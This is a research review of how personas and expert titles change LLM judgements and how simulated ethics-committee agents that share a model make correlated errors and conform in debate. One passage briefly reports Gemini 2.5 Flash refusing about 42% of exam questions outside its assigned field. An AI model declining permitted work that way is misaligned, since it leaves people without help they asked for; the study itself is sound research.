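A better test would be easy to run. One case describes a 35-year-old woman with a worsening nerve disease who asks for an experimental gene therapy that might help her walk or might cause irreversible harm. It mentions both a neurologist and an ethics committee, and ends by asking what "they" should do. Researchers could write three versions that differ only in whether the woman, the neurologist or the committee has the final say, and run each many times.

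Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, asked models to rate who was to blame in 131 everyday disputes from an internet forum, on a scale from 1 (the storyteller) to 5 (the opponent). When told to imagine being one of the two sides, both GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick put more of the blame on the other side than they did as outside observers. GPT-4o's average rating was 2.72 as an outside observer, 3.30 as the storyteller and 1.82 as the opponent.

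This result supports the idea that a position in the case can change a moral judgement, which is a reason for caution about Mirror's investigator agent, since it plays a party to the dispute. It doesn't show that mentioning a committee also changes judgements. Until someone tests that, researchers simulating an ethics committee should still tell the no-role control that a committee will decide. Otherwise, a difference between the lawyer agent and the control might come from the mention of a committee rather than the lawyer role.

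### Four personas for a moral assistant

A persona can also affect how a model helps someone else decide. Wu, Wang and Liu (2026) compared four personas on five models in *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*. The Socratic persona asks probing questions and refuses to give direct answers. The Guardian Angel offers comfort, and the Rational Counselor weighs costs, benefits and principles. The Virtue Exemplar is supposed to combine all three approaches as the situation requires.

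Each persona discussed six dilemmas, including a prenatal diagnosis, a fraud at work and a single organ that two patients need. The 120 conversations each had three turns, in which the user asked for help, pushed back, and then asked directly what the assistant would choose.

The principal researcher and a student who didn't know the hypotheses rated the conversations from 1 to 7 on six qualities: support for the user's autonomy, help with reasoning, recognition of emotion, neutrality about values, constructive challenge and rapport. Both rated about a fifth of the conversations, with an average kappa of 0.73 for their agreement, and the principal researcher rated the rest alone. The transcripts had no labels, but raters could easily recognize an assistant that kept answering with questions.

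| Persona | Average rating | Balance | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socratic | 5.95 | 0.77 | 4.60 |
| Guardian Angel | 5.92 | 0.82 | 4.86 |
| Rational Counselor | 4.02 | 0.78 | 3.13 |
| Virtue Exemplar | 5.64 | 0.95 | 5.36 |

The Virtue Exemplar had the highest final score because the scoring formula rewards even ratings as well as high ones. The formula multiplies the average of the six ratings by balance, which is 1 minus the ratio of their standard deviation to their average. On the average alone, the Socratic persona came first and the Virtue Exemplar third. The Virtue Exemplar's high balance is unsurprising, since it was prompted to mix the other three styles.

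Wu and colleagues also conclude that the Guardian Angel works best in bioethical crises and the Socratic persona in existential dilemmas. Their published scores combine all six dilemmas, so readers can't check this.

The study is decent evidence that detailed personas change how a model talks to someone with a moral problem. It has no control condition without a role, so it can't show whether any persona was better than the ordinary model. It also doesn't report how the personas' choices in the third turn compared, so the Socratic and Guardian Angel assistants may have given the organ to the same patient.

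### Whether a questionnaire predicts a protocol review

A designer could give each persona a moral questionnaire before putting it on a panel, which would take much less computation than running full reviews. The questionnaire would help only if personas that answer differently also review differently, and there is good reason to doubt that they do.

The most direct evidence comes from Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. They gave seven models eight demographic personas, such as an elderly person or a right-wing person, and compared the resulting changes in the models' values with differences between real groups in a European survey. They measured similarity with the cosine, which is 1 when two patterns have the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. On a 40-item questionnaire about values,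 the average cosine was 0.60, so the personas shifted the answers in roughly the same direction as the differences between real groups, but by more than three times as much.

The researchers then measured how probable each model found various prewritten replies to realistic questions from users, and the average cosine was −0.03. The personas still changed the models' preferences, but not in the human direction. One likely reason is that the models could usually identify which value a questionnaire item was meant to measure, but could rarely do so for the realistic replies. A protocol is more like the realistic questions in this respect, since the sleep-app study contains no obvious sign that it tests respect for authority.

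Studies without personas also found gaps between models' self-reports and their behaviour. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models the same Moral Foundations Questionnaire that Costa and colleagues used, then asked them for advice on realistic dilemmas. The scores did not match the advice. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that 25 models' descriptions of themselves poorly predicted their behaviour, even in scenarios built from the same statements.

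However, characters clearly can change judgements about concrete cases. The surgical chair's traits alone changed how often it chose to operate at once. Liu and colleagues also gave their models 500 personas, and political ideology and personality affected the blame ratings most. The personas mostly changed how much blame the models assigned, not which side got more of it. GPT-4o's average rating for every group of personas stayed on the storyteller's side of the scale, as it did with no persona. In a committee, personas might therefore make objections stronger or milder without changing the vote.

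Whether a model's statements about itself predict its behaviour also depends on what the questions ask and when. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes in specific tasks and then had them do the tasks. In tests of risk-taking, honesty and resistance to social pressure, the average correlation between statements and behaviour was 0.40, about as high as in people. A general personality questionnaire predicted almost none of the models' behaviour.

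The 0.40 came from models that answered the questions and did the task in one conversation, where their answers could influence what they did next. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation between answers and behaviour fell from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty, and from 0.47 to about zero for yielding to social pressure. Personas made the models' statements more consistent between conversations but did not make their behaviour match those statements.

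Models' questionnaire answers can also fail to match their decisions because the questionnaire asked about the wrong thing. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) found that models held patients responsible for habits such as heavy drinking, rating their responsibility at 4.4 out of 5 on average. Yet when a patient with such a habit and a patient without one needed the same kidney, most models chose at random. This fits the models' other answer that deciding on the basis of the habit would be unfair. A question about fairness would have predicted the decision much better than one about responsibility.

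In the same experiment, changing the facts of the case, rather than the assigned character, sometimes shifted both ratings and decisions. When the patient could not have known about the health risk, the models assigned less responsibility. Those that answered without extended reasoning also gave the kidney to the other patient less often, in 13% of cases instead of 37%.

A general moral questionnaire is therefore a poor way to choose the members of a simulated committee. Questions about the review itself might work better. A researcher could ask each persona how large a payment to teenagers it would accept. The researcher could then give it the sleep-app protocol in a new conversation, with a payment of $30 in some runs and $300 in others. If the personas that named the lowest limits were also the ones that objected to $300, the short question could replace many full reviews.

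## What an expert title changes: wording, accuracy or decision

Most of the characters in the previous section were given values or temperaments, but committee members are usually given a job title. A short prompt such as "you are a lawyer" could make a model better at law, lead it to mention legal problems it knows about but would otherwise have left out, or just make its review sound as if a lawyer had written it.

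In studies from 2025 and 2026, an expert title reliably changed the wording of a model's answers and sometimes changed which topics came up, but it often had little effect on decisions. The studies mostly suggest that a title does not make a model more knowledgeable. Almost all of this evidence comes from exams, medical cases and ordinary requests to chatbots, so applying it to ethics committees takes some guesswork.

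### GPT-5 as three cancer specialists

A tumour board is a meeting at which cancer specialists agree on a patient's treatment. Stifini and colleagues took 100 cases that the board at their hospital in Tübingen, Germany, had decided in 2022 and 2023, 20 for each of five types of digestive cancer. They gave GPT-5 the information the board had used and asked it, in separate runs, to recommend a treatment as a surgical oncologist, a medical oncologist (who treats cancer with drugs) and a radiation oncologist. Two reviewers sorted the answers into nine categories, such as surgery, drug treatment and further tests, for comparison with the board's decisions.

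| GPT-5's title | Answers with content from that speciality | Answers that decide on another speciality's treatment | Same category as the real board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical oncologist | 94% | 61% | 84% |
| Medical oncologist | 98% | 38% | 84% |
| Radiation oncologist | 99% | 56% | 78% |

The titles clearly changed the wording but had much less effect on the decisions. All three specialists chose the same category for 72 of the 100 patients. This is better evidence than their similar rates of agreement with the board, because the surgical and medical oncologists each failed to match the board on 16 patients and so could have disagreed with each other on as many as 32.

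Some of the disagreement over the other 28 may be due to chance, because each specialist answered only once per patient. The categories are also broad, so two specialists who both chose surgery could have recommended different operations.

The study did not test GPT-5 without a role. In the version closest to a control, GPT-5 was told to act as the whole board, and it matched the real board in 83 of the 100 cases. The results therefore show that three titles led to similar decisions, but GPT-5 without a title might have decided differently. The differences in agreement between the versions were not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the versions are equivalent, because 100 cases are too few to detect a gap of a few percentage points.

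In another version, GPT-5 wrote the reasoning of all three specialists in one answer and then stated a consensus. The surgeon now decided on other specialities' treatments in only 20% of cases, the medical oncologist in 7% and the radiation oncologist in 6%. Their texts also became much less alike. A lawyer agent might also refrain from judging the statistics if its prompt listed the other members of the committee.

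However, staying in role did not improve the decisions. The consensus matched the real board in 82 cases, about as often as the separate specialists did. The separate specialists' answers matched the board 88% of the time when they combined their own speciality with another's, and 76% of the time when they kept to one.

### Experts, students and toddlers taking exams

Exams with agreed answers test knowledge more directly. In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) gave six models 198 very hard science questions and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry. The prompts called the model a world-class expert in one of eight subjects, a layperson, a young child or a toddler. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt it was given.

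Expert titles did not reliably improve accuracy, even when the expertise matched the question. On the set that included law, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert title. The sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gained about 9 points as an engineering expert, but its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed no such gain. On the science questions, the only significant improvement came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child who sometimes mixes things up. With dozens of comparisons, a result like this can easily occur by chance.

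On the science questions, the control's standard system prompt already called the model "a very intelligent assistant". An expert title might look slightly better against an empty prompt, but the models got little benefit from adding a more specific title to this one.

Titles that imply ignorance were more harmful, and all three low-knowledge personas lowered o4-mini's accuracy on the science questions. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had an expert title from an unrelated field, it refused to answer in about 42% of trials, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. Such refusals would be a nuisance in an exam but might be realistic on a committee, where a lawyer can reasonably leave a dosing question to a doctor.

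*Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation* (Liang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on medical exams. It compared doctor titles with a plain request for the answer and with an irrelevant sentence in place of the title. Accuracy differed by less than 2 points on two of the three exams and hardly at all on the third. The seniority of the role also made little difference. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4o scored 80% as a medical student and 78% as an expert doctor, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 89% and 90%.

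*The Persona Paradox*, a 2026 study of medical personas, is a counterexample. The personas raised accuracy by up to about 20% on critical-care tasks and lowered it by similar amounts in primary care. The tasks included triage, where the model has to judge how urgently a patient needs help. This may be because a title such as "emergency physician" makes the model treat more cases as urgent, which would help when most patients are seriously ill and hurt when most are not. If so, the title would have changed the model's threshold for calling a case urgent without adding any medical knowledge.

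### What small models gain and lose

Expert titles can lower small models' exam scores. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, about the size of Mirror's EthicsLLM. On a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one.

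In one example, a model had to find the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36, since only a double one totals less than 3. With a maths expert persona, it wrongly counted nine outcomes below 3.

A model's score can drop even if it can still recall the facts. With expert prompts, Llama 3.1 8B's social-science score fell from 77% to 22%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The model may often have replied in a form that the scoring program couldn't read.

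Results on open-ended tasks were more mixed. On a 10-point scale, long expert personas raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information from a text and by 0.60 for science and technology questions, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding. Writing improved too, partly because the answers had a more professional format. Hu and colleagues point out that the science persona gives answers a structure that the judge, another language model, scores more highly, but adds no facts.

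The largest gain was in refusing harmful requests. A detailed "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one test from 53% to 71%, and the shortest version raised it by about 9 points. Refusing is a decision, so some titles evidently change decisions, at least in small models. Unlike "surgical oncologist", the title "safety monitor" suggests caution, and "bioethicist" may fall somewhere in between.

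The team then built PRISM, a system that learns when to use a persona. The model writes practice questions, answers each with and without an expert persona, and compares the two answers twice, with their order reversed the second time. It learns to use the expert style only for questions like those where the persona answer was preferred both times. In one model, PRISM used the expert style for about 6% of the multiple-choice questions but for around three-quarters of the safety tests. That model scored 73.5 overall with PRISM, 71.8 with no persona and 72.2 with an expert persona on every question.

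### Deeper answers that are harder to read

Overall scores can hide changes that cancel out. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions in six fields. It answered without a role, as a general expert in the field, and as whichever of 38 specialists another model considered most suitable. A third model, which didn't know which prompt had produced which answer, scored the answers from 1 to 5:

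| | No role | General expert | Chosen specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |
| Overall | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

The specialist's answers were deeper but less clear, and accuracy barely changed. They were also much longer, and a judge may mistake extra caveats and technical terms for expertise.

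The chosen specialist scored higher than the plain model in medicine (4.46 against 4.39) and psychology (4.45 against 4.39). In law, the plain model scored highest of all the versions, at 4.25. Xiao and colleagues think this is because their legal questions more often asked for an explanation, while the medical and psychological ones more often asked for advice. Across all fields, the specialist scored slightly higher than the plain model on requests for advice and lower on requests for explanations.

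A protocol review is closer to advice, so the low legal scores may not count against a simulated lawyer. The loss of clarity could still be a problem, because the researchers who receive the review have to understand what to change.

### Expert content and missed instructions

Newer models showed the same kind of trade-off in Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. The researchers collected real requests in which users had asked a chatbot to answer as some kind of professional. They wrote each request in two versions, one with the role and one without, and added the same checkable instructions to both, such as an exact number of sentences. The table shows how the scores of five of the eight models changed when the role was present, in percentage points:

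| Model | Depth of expertise | Following exact instructions | Avoiding unsupported specifics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | −28.9 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | −29.3 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | −20.1 | +0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | −30.1 | −0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −17.0 | −1.0 |

The depth of the answers rose clearly in six of the eight models. A language model scored the answers, but its depth scores agreed well with those of three human annotators. The gains remained after the researchers accounted for answer length.

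One request asked for a way to detect and prevent sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. When the request included no expert title, the answer described a generic prediction program. Adding only "as a data scientist" changed more than the answer's style. The new answer covered the shortage of sepsis cases in the data and included a clinical warning that large amounts of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury.

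However, compliance with exact instructions fell by 17 to 30 points in all eight models. A program checked compliance, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's taste, and longer answers don't explain it. Compliance fell most for instructions about the content of the answer and less for those about its outer format.

Roles had a much smaller effect on unsupported specifics, which are details such as statistics, citations and names with no basis in the conversation. These became slightly more common in most of the models, but the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for answer length. Roles seem to make answers longer and more detailed, which leaves more room for unsupported claims. Nobody checked whether the claims were false, so some may have been correct.

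### Why a title adds no knowledge

A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, which store what it has learned. The prompt is part of the text that the model continues, so "you are a lawyer" makes the words and subjects typical of lawyers more probable. A title can therefore bring out knowledge that the model already has, but it can't add knowledge of a law that the model never encountered.

This can still be useful in a review. Imagine three legal problems in the sleep-app study, with invented probabilities that a model flags each one:

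| Problem | No title | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| It is unclear who consents for the teenagers | 95% | 95% |
| The protocol doesn't say who pays for injuries | 20% | 70% |
| The data plan breaks a new law that the model has never encountered | 0% | 0% |

Average recall would rise from 38% to 55%, even though the model would know no more law. An exam would probably miss this gain, because a question about who must compensate an injured participant already names the topic, so the model doesn't need the title to prompt it. The exam results are good evidence that titles add no knowledge, but they are little help in predicting which problems a model will raise when it has a long protocol and no list of questions.

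An expert title can also contain a hint. *Principled Personas*, a 2025 study of expert prompts, includes an exam question about the constitutional case against a state law on who can own farmland. The prompts for it range from "You are an expert in law" to one that names an expert in constitutional challenges to state statutes, which almost repeats the question. An ethics review doesn't start with a question about a particular problem, so a title as narrow as "expert in compensation for research injuries" would reveal one of the problems the agent is supposed to flag.

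Liang and colleagues looked for signs of separate expertise inside three of their models. They identified the units whose activity changed most when the prompt included a doctor's title, and switched them off. If a model used a different part of its network for each title, switching off the resident's units should have reduced its performance more when it was prompted as a resident than as a medical student. Yet the choice of which title's units to switch off made almost no difference. The titles did change the models' internal activity, but mostly in the early and middle layers, and the differences shrank in the later ones.

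This fits the idea that giving a model a doctor's title affects its wording more than its reasoning. But the models were again answering exam questions, and most of the titles were different ranks of doctor, so the experiment can't rule out larger differences between, for example, a lawyer and a doctor reading a protocol.

### Titles in reviews of clinical trials

*Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, a 2026 study of simulated personas, comes closer to a committee's work. Three models judged what deserved priority in a screening review for a clinical trial. They answered as 800 personas from four professional groups, including research coordinators. The most common priority differed between groups, but each group's was the same in all three models.

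One of the models, GPT-5.6-Sol, also did the task without the personas. The association between professional group and priority (Cramér's V) then fell from 0.93 to 0.06, and 58% to 63% of the answers in each group prioritized checking eligibility completely.

So role prompts can strongly change what a model focuses on when it reviews material from a trial. But besides titles, these personas' descriptions included professional responsibilities and the aspects of the review to consider, much like the lawyer persona with a checklist. A bare title might have had a far smaller effect. The study also had no answers from real professionals, so it can't show whether research coordinators would choose the same priority.

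In *Large Language Models for Clinical Trial Protocol Assessments*, Shin, Bhat and Ramanathan (2025) told GPT-4o that it was an expert at the US Food and Drug Administration with 20 years of experience, and gave it the complete protocols for 15 trials, with a median length of 178 pages. GPT-4o extracted basic facts about the trials with 95% accuracy. In one case, it placed a study in Japan because the participants were of Japanese descent, although the site was in the United States.

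The researchers did not repeat the task without the title, so the 95% can't be credited to it. They also gave the same title to the two models that graded GPT-4o's assessments of the statistical plans. This is common practice, so a study can use an expert title at every stage without testing whether it has any effect.

### What to expect from a simulated lawyer or bioethicist

Neither Mirror nor ADEPT compared an agent that had a professional title with an otherwise identical agent that had none. For ethics review, all of the effects below are therefore inferences from other tasks:

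| Expected effect of a title | Closest measurement | What the ethics simulations add |
|---|---|---|
| More flags from the title's own field | Depth rose clearly in six of eight models tested by Ji and colleagues | Two extra flags from Mirror, with no untitled control |
| More invented detail | A small rise in most of the same models, largely because answers grew longer | Nonexistent studies cited in ADEPT, with no untitled control |
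| More missed instructions | A drop of 17 to 30 points in all eight models | Nothing |
| Often the same verdict | Stifini and colleagues found that three specialists agreed on 72 of 100 patients | The same policy from two ADEPT panels, which met once each |

An agent given the title "lawyer" is more likely to flag extra issues than one given the title "bioethicist". A prompt that asks for an ethics review already brings up consent, risk and fairness, so "bioethicist" may add little. Liability and data ownership are less central to the task, so "lawyer" has more to add there.

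Invented detail would cause the most trouble in the lawyer's review. In a sample of unsupported claims from the largest Qwen model that Ji and colleagues tested, a third were statistics and a quarter were names of people, institutions or other entities. The legal equivalent would be a precise reference to a regulation that doesn't exist or doesn't apply. A committee could waste time looking for it, or might not check it because it looks professional.

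Missed instructions could affect how a panel works. In ADEPT, for example, an agent that omitted the markers around its vote would lose its vote. This risk may be fairly small, because instructions about outer format held up better than others. Agents would probably be worse at following an instruction to raise at most five concerns or not to comment on statistics.

Extra flags may not affect the verdict if the model would have asked for changes anyway. The title might matter more when a study is on the borderline between approval and rejection, especially if the title suggests caution, as "safety monitor" does. Instructions about how to behave can have a much larger effect than a title, as they did for the simulated surgical chair.

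Describing a simulated lay member as someone with no special training could lead the model to misread the protocol without contributing anything a real lay member would. A similar description lowered the accuracy of some models in tests by Basil and colleagues. It may be better to describe only what the member knows, such as what it is like to be the parent of an anxious teenager.

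## When all the members run on the same model

Agents that run on the same model tend to miss the same problems, whatever roles they are assigned. Agreement among six of them is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among six people who worked separately.

Two things can make the agents agree too much. Their shared training can lead them to make the same errors even before they read each other's reviews. Once they read the reviews, an agent with a correct objection may drop it and side with the majority. Keeping the reviews private prevents the second problem but not the first.

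### How many independent reviewers six agents are worth

Suppose a lawyer agent and a bioethicist agent review the same 100 protocols, and each reaches the wrong verdict on 30. Both would be wrong on about 9 protocols if their errors were independent, and on about 22 if their errors had a correlation of 0.6 (where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics to turn this correlation into an effective number of reviewers:

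effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of reviewers and r is the average correlation between the errors of any two. If n independent reviewers each give a score with variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective number is how many independent reviewers would produce an equally variable average. For six reviewers with r = 0.6:

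6 / (1 + 5 × 0.6) = 6 / 4 = 1.5

Adding agents hardly helps. Twelve would count as 1.6, and no number of them could count as more than 1/r, or 1.67.

The formula assumes that the reviewers' errors vary by about the same amount, that every pair's errors are about equally correlated, and that all scores have equal weight. In the formula, r is the correlation between reviewers' errors, not between their verdicts. Two excellent reviewers would agree on nearly everything because both were right, so their agreement alone would not justify counting them as one reviewer. Researchers can therefore measure r only on protocols with a known correct verdict, and ethics review has few of those.

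A constant bias doesn't change r. If all six agents rate every study as slightly safer than it is, averaging their ratings leaves that error unchanged. The formula also doesn't apply directly to pooled flags, where one reviewer is enough to raise a problem.

The effective number also depends on what the panel is for. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared the answers of 32 models with those of many people on three language tasks. When the researchers counted only right and wrong answers, the 32 models were worth about two independent votes. For estimating how people would divide over a question, the models were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen human answers.

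### What personas do to shared errors

Kohli asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Rewording the prompt made little difference to the correlation, but asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46.

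Kohli did not test personas. Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026), in *Social Chain of Thought*, did, with medical specialists that all ran on one model and listed possible diagnoses for short case descriptions. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automated labelling for online shops, separates judges from the same model family from judges in different families. The last column below applies the formula to six reviewers in each case:

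| Reviewers | Correlation of errors | Six of them count as |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same persona (Coburn and colleagues) | 0.69 | 1.3 |
| Same model, different personas (Coburn and colleagues) | 0.65 | 1.4 |
| Same model family (*SynthAVE*) | 0.53 | 1.6 |
| Different families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.0 |
| Different families (*SynthAVE*) | 0.34 | 2.2 |
| People (calculated from Kohli's estimates) | 0.08–0.16 | 3.3–4.3 |

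This comparison is rough because the tasks differ. Still, giving the agents different specialities reduced the correlation only from 0.69 to 0.65, and the uncertainty ranges of those two figures overlap. With a second model, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.64. Some of the correlation must come from cases that are hard for everyone, including human doctors. People share errors too, so six human members don't provide six independent opinions either.

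The specialists still found more of the accepted diagnoses. With one model, a single answer included 53% of them. Combining 35 repeated answers by majority vote raised this only to 54%, but five specialists who pooled, debated and ranked their suggestions reached 61%. A list can improve when just one specialist adds a diagnosis the others missed, even if the five make mostly the same mistakes.

However, the comparison favours the specialists, because all their suggestions went onto a shared list before the debate, while a majority vote discards a diagnosis that appears in only one or two of the 35 answers. Coburn and colleagues also didn't run five agents without specialities through the same process. For an ethics committee, the result suggests that personas may lengthen the list of concerns without making the votes much more independent.

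Assigned roles may add some diversity to a committee whose members all run on the same model. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026), language models given different personas judged how similar stories were, and the majority vote was right 1.4 to 5.0 percentage points more often than the average persona. Some of those votes combined different models as well as different personas.

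### Separating the model from the persona

In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) tested directly whether the model or the persona matters more. They simulated a social network of 20 to 40 agents that wrote posts and commented on each other's. The personas came from real accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Each simulation used two, three or four models to run the agents, and the researchers rotated the models so that the same persona appeared on different ones. They ran 214 simulations, using five models in total.

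| What the researchers measured | Model | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in comments per post, two models | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| The same, three models | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| The same, four models | 31.7% | 5.6% |
| How often a program could identify it from the text | 92% | 33% |

In simulations with two models, an agent's model and persona mattered about equally for how many comments its posts received, but with four models, the model mattered much more. The choice of models may explain part of this increase. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b attracted the most comments and Mistral's Magistral the fewest. Every four-model simulation included both, but only one of the ten possible pairs did.

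The last row is easy to misread because the program chose among five models but 43 personas. Guessing would identify the model about 20% of the time and the persona about 2%. Compared with those rates, the personas were clearly recognizable, but texts by the same model in different personas were usually more alike than texts by different models in the same persona.

The Moltbook result comes from comments on a social network rather than verdicts. In the simulated surgical department, by contrast, changing the rules for the chair's conduct affected its decisions far more than changing the model did. Those rules told the chair how to decide, while the Moltbook personas consisted of a short biography and some old posts. A persona seems to matter most when its instructions directly address the behaviour being studied.

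In a committee that mixes models, the lawyer agent may run on a model whose style attracts replies. The other agents may then discuss its concerns more than the bioethicist's, and a researcher could mistake this for an effect of legal expertise. Rotating the models among the roles helps separate the two effects, but with six roles and six models, it takes six rotations to run every role on every model once. A committee that runs on one model avoids this confusion, so it's a reasonable choice for studying roles, even though it's a poor way to get independent opinions.

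### When the agents read each other

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) describes an experiment with eight copies of one model. The researchers divided the copies into two groups, gave each group a different private brief about a public budget, and had the agents talk in pairs over 30 rounds. The agents answered a ten-item personality questionnaire, unrelated to budgets, before and after the conversations.

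Across five personality traits, the answers of agents that had conversations shifted by a total of about 0.9 points more than those of agents with the same briefs but no conversations, or about 0.18 points per trait. The result was nearly the same for two budgets. But agents that used the same number of requests to write alone also shifted, by about three-quarters as much, and the difference between talking and writing alone could easily be chance (p = 0.14 and 0.39). The experiment is therefore good evidence that a long history changes a model's answers to unrelated questions, but only weakly supports the idea that the history has to include colleagues.

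The agents stop being independent simply because each has the others' words in its prompt. Zheng and colleagues therefore count each group discussion as one observation, however many agents took part. By this rule, the twelve ballots in Zohny's two ADEPT debates count as two observations, and a test with ten debates per panel would have ten observations per panel, not sixty.

More direct evidence of conformity comes from questions with known answers. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) had three agents with different personas, all running on the small model Qwen3-8B, debate for three rounds. They counted how often an agent switched from the right answer to the majority's wrong one in the next round, and how often it switched from a wrong answer to the majority's right one.

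They also built a remedy called DEAR, in which two small control programs manage the debate without changing the language model. After each round, the programs compare the agents' conclusions and reasoning. One then selects whose answers each agent will see next, and the other adjusts how random each agent's next answer will be.

| Questions | Right minority gives in: ordinary debate | With DEAR | Wrong minority corrects itself: ordinary debate | With DEAR |
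|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 43% | 13% | 65% | 84% |
| Harder maths | 51% | 18% | 74% | 83% |
| School science | 23% | 14% | 75% | 95% |
| Common misconceptions | 42% | 18% | 79% | 87% |

In ordinary debate, agents often gave up right answers, but they corrected wrong ones even more often. A rule that told agents to stand firm would reduce both kinds of change. With DEAR, agents gave up right answers less often and corrected wrong ones more often, partly because DEAR isolated agents at useful moments. In one physics example, two agents were wrong and one was right. DEAR hid the wrong answers from the agent that was right for a round while showing its reasoning to the other two, and all three eventually agreed on the right answer.

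DEAR's control programs would be hard to train for ethics committees. Their training took only about four hours on one graphics card, but it used questions with known answers and rewarded the programs when the group was right. There is no comparable answer key for deciding whether $300 is too much to pay a teenager. Programs trained on maths raised accuracy on questions about common misconceptions from 72% to 76%, compared with 83.5% for programs trained on similar questions. The misconception questions also had correct answers, so transfer to ethical judgement would be a much bigger step.

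### Authority and majority in place of evidence

In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check the discussions of simulated medical teams for ten kinds of failure. The discussions came from 14,400 test cases across six systems. In 98% of cases, agents repeated their first views at some point without re-examining the evidence. In 29%, the final stage treated an agent's role as a reason to believe that agent. In 5%, a wrong consensus overrode a correct minority.

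Two examples show that following the relevant specialist or the majority is no substitute for checking the answer. In one, two specialists stuck to the same reading of a pelvic scan, but the agent that wrote the conclusion followed the one labelled "Radiology" and changed the answer. In the other, an agent with the radiology role correctly saw enlarged ventricles in a brain scan, but the conclusion followed two colleagues who thought the ventricles were normal. The audit also found three specialists who chose the same answer using incompatible rules for staging cancer. The agent summarizing their views described the conflict as a difference in terminology.

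The 5% figure is not directly comparable with the 23–51% given above for ordinary debate because the two have different denominators. Zhu and colleagues counted all cases, including the many with no correct minority, while Wu, Song and colleagues counted only those with one. The audit's figures are also approximate, since doctors rejected 48 of the 200 failures they checked from those the auditing model had reported.

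Reliance on authority rose from 35% of first summaries to 69% of third ones. Longer discussion may cause this, or the cases that reach a third round may be the more disputed ones. Either way, the rise is a reason to check how Mirror's secretary agent merges the experts' concerns. It might keep a weak legal concern because a "legal expert" raised it and drop a good concern from the social representative.

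### Private first reviews

The simplest remedy for conformity is to collect every agent's verdict before any discussion. Wu, Song and colleagues compared a majority vote of this kind with ordinary debate and with DEAR. The numbers in brackets are thousands of tokens (short pieces of text) per question, a rough measure of cost:

| Model and questions | Private vote | Ordinary debate | DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
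| Qwen3-8B, general | 68.2% (3.0) | 65.5% (24.3) | 73.7% (7.6) |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 65.2% (4.5) | 65.3% (33.5) | 72.3% (10.9) |
| GPT-4o mini, general | 68.9% (1.7) | 69.6% (19.5) | 75.0% (8.4) |
| GPT-4o mini, maths | 55.5% (2.0) | 56.9% (22.2) | 65.1% (11.1) |

The private vote was about as accurate as ordinary debate and used between a twelfth and a seventh as much text, but it gave wrong agents no chance to learn from right ones. If a committee saves the private reviews and then holds a discussion, agents can still learn from each other, and people can see who changed position and why. ADEPT's secret ballot protects the agents' independence less than private reviews do, because the agents have read each other's arguments before they vote.

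### Mixed models

Private reviews don't remove the errors that members share, and the obvious way to reduce them is to use different models. In ordinary debates on graduate-level science questions, giving three copies of Qwen3-8B different personas raised accuracy only from 40.0% to 40.7%. Replacing two of the copies with other small models, without personas, raised it to 57.3%. Much of that gain may have come from the added models being better at the questions rather than from the models being different.

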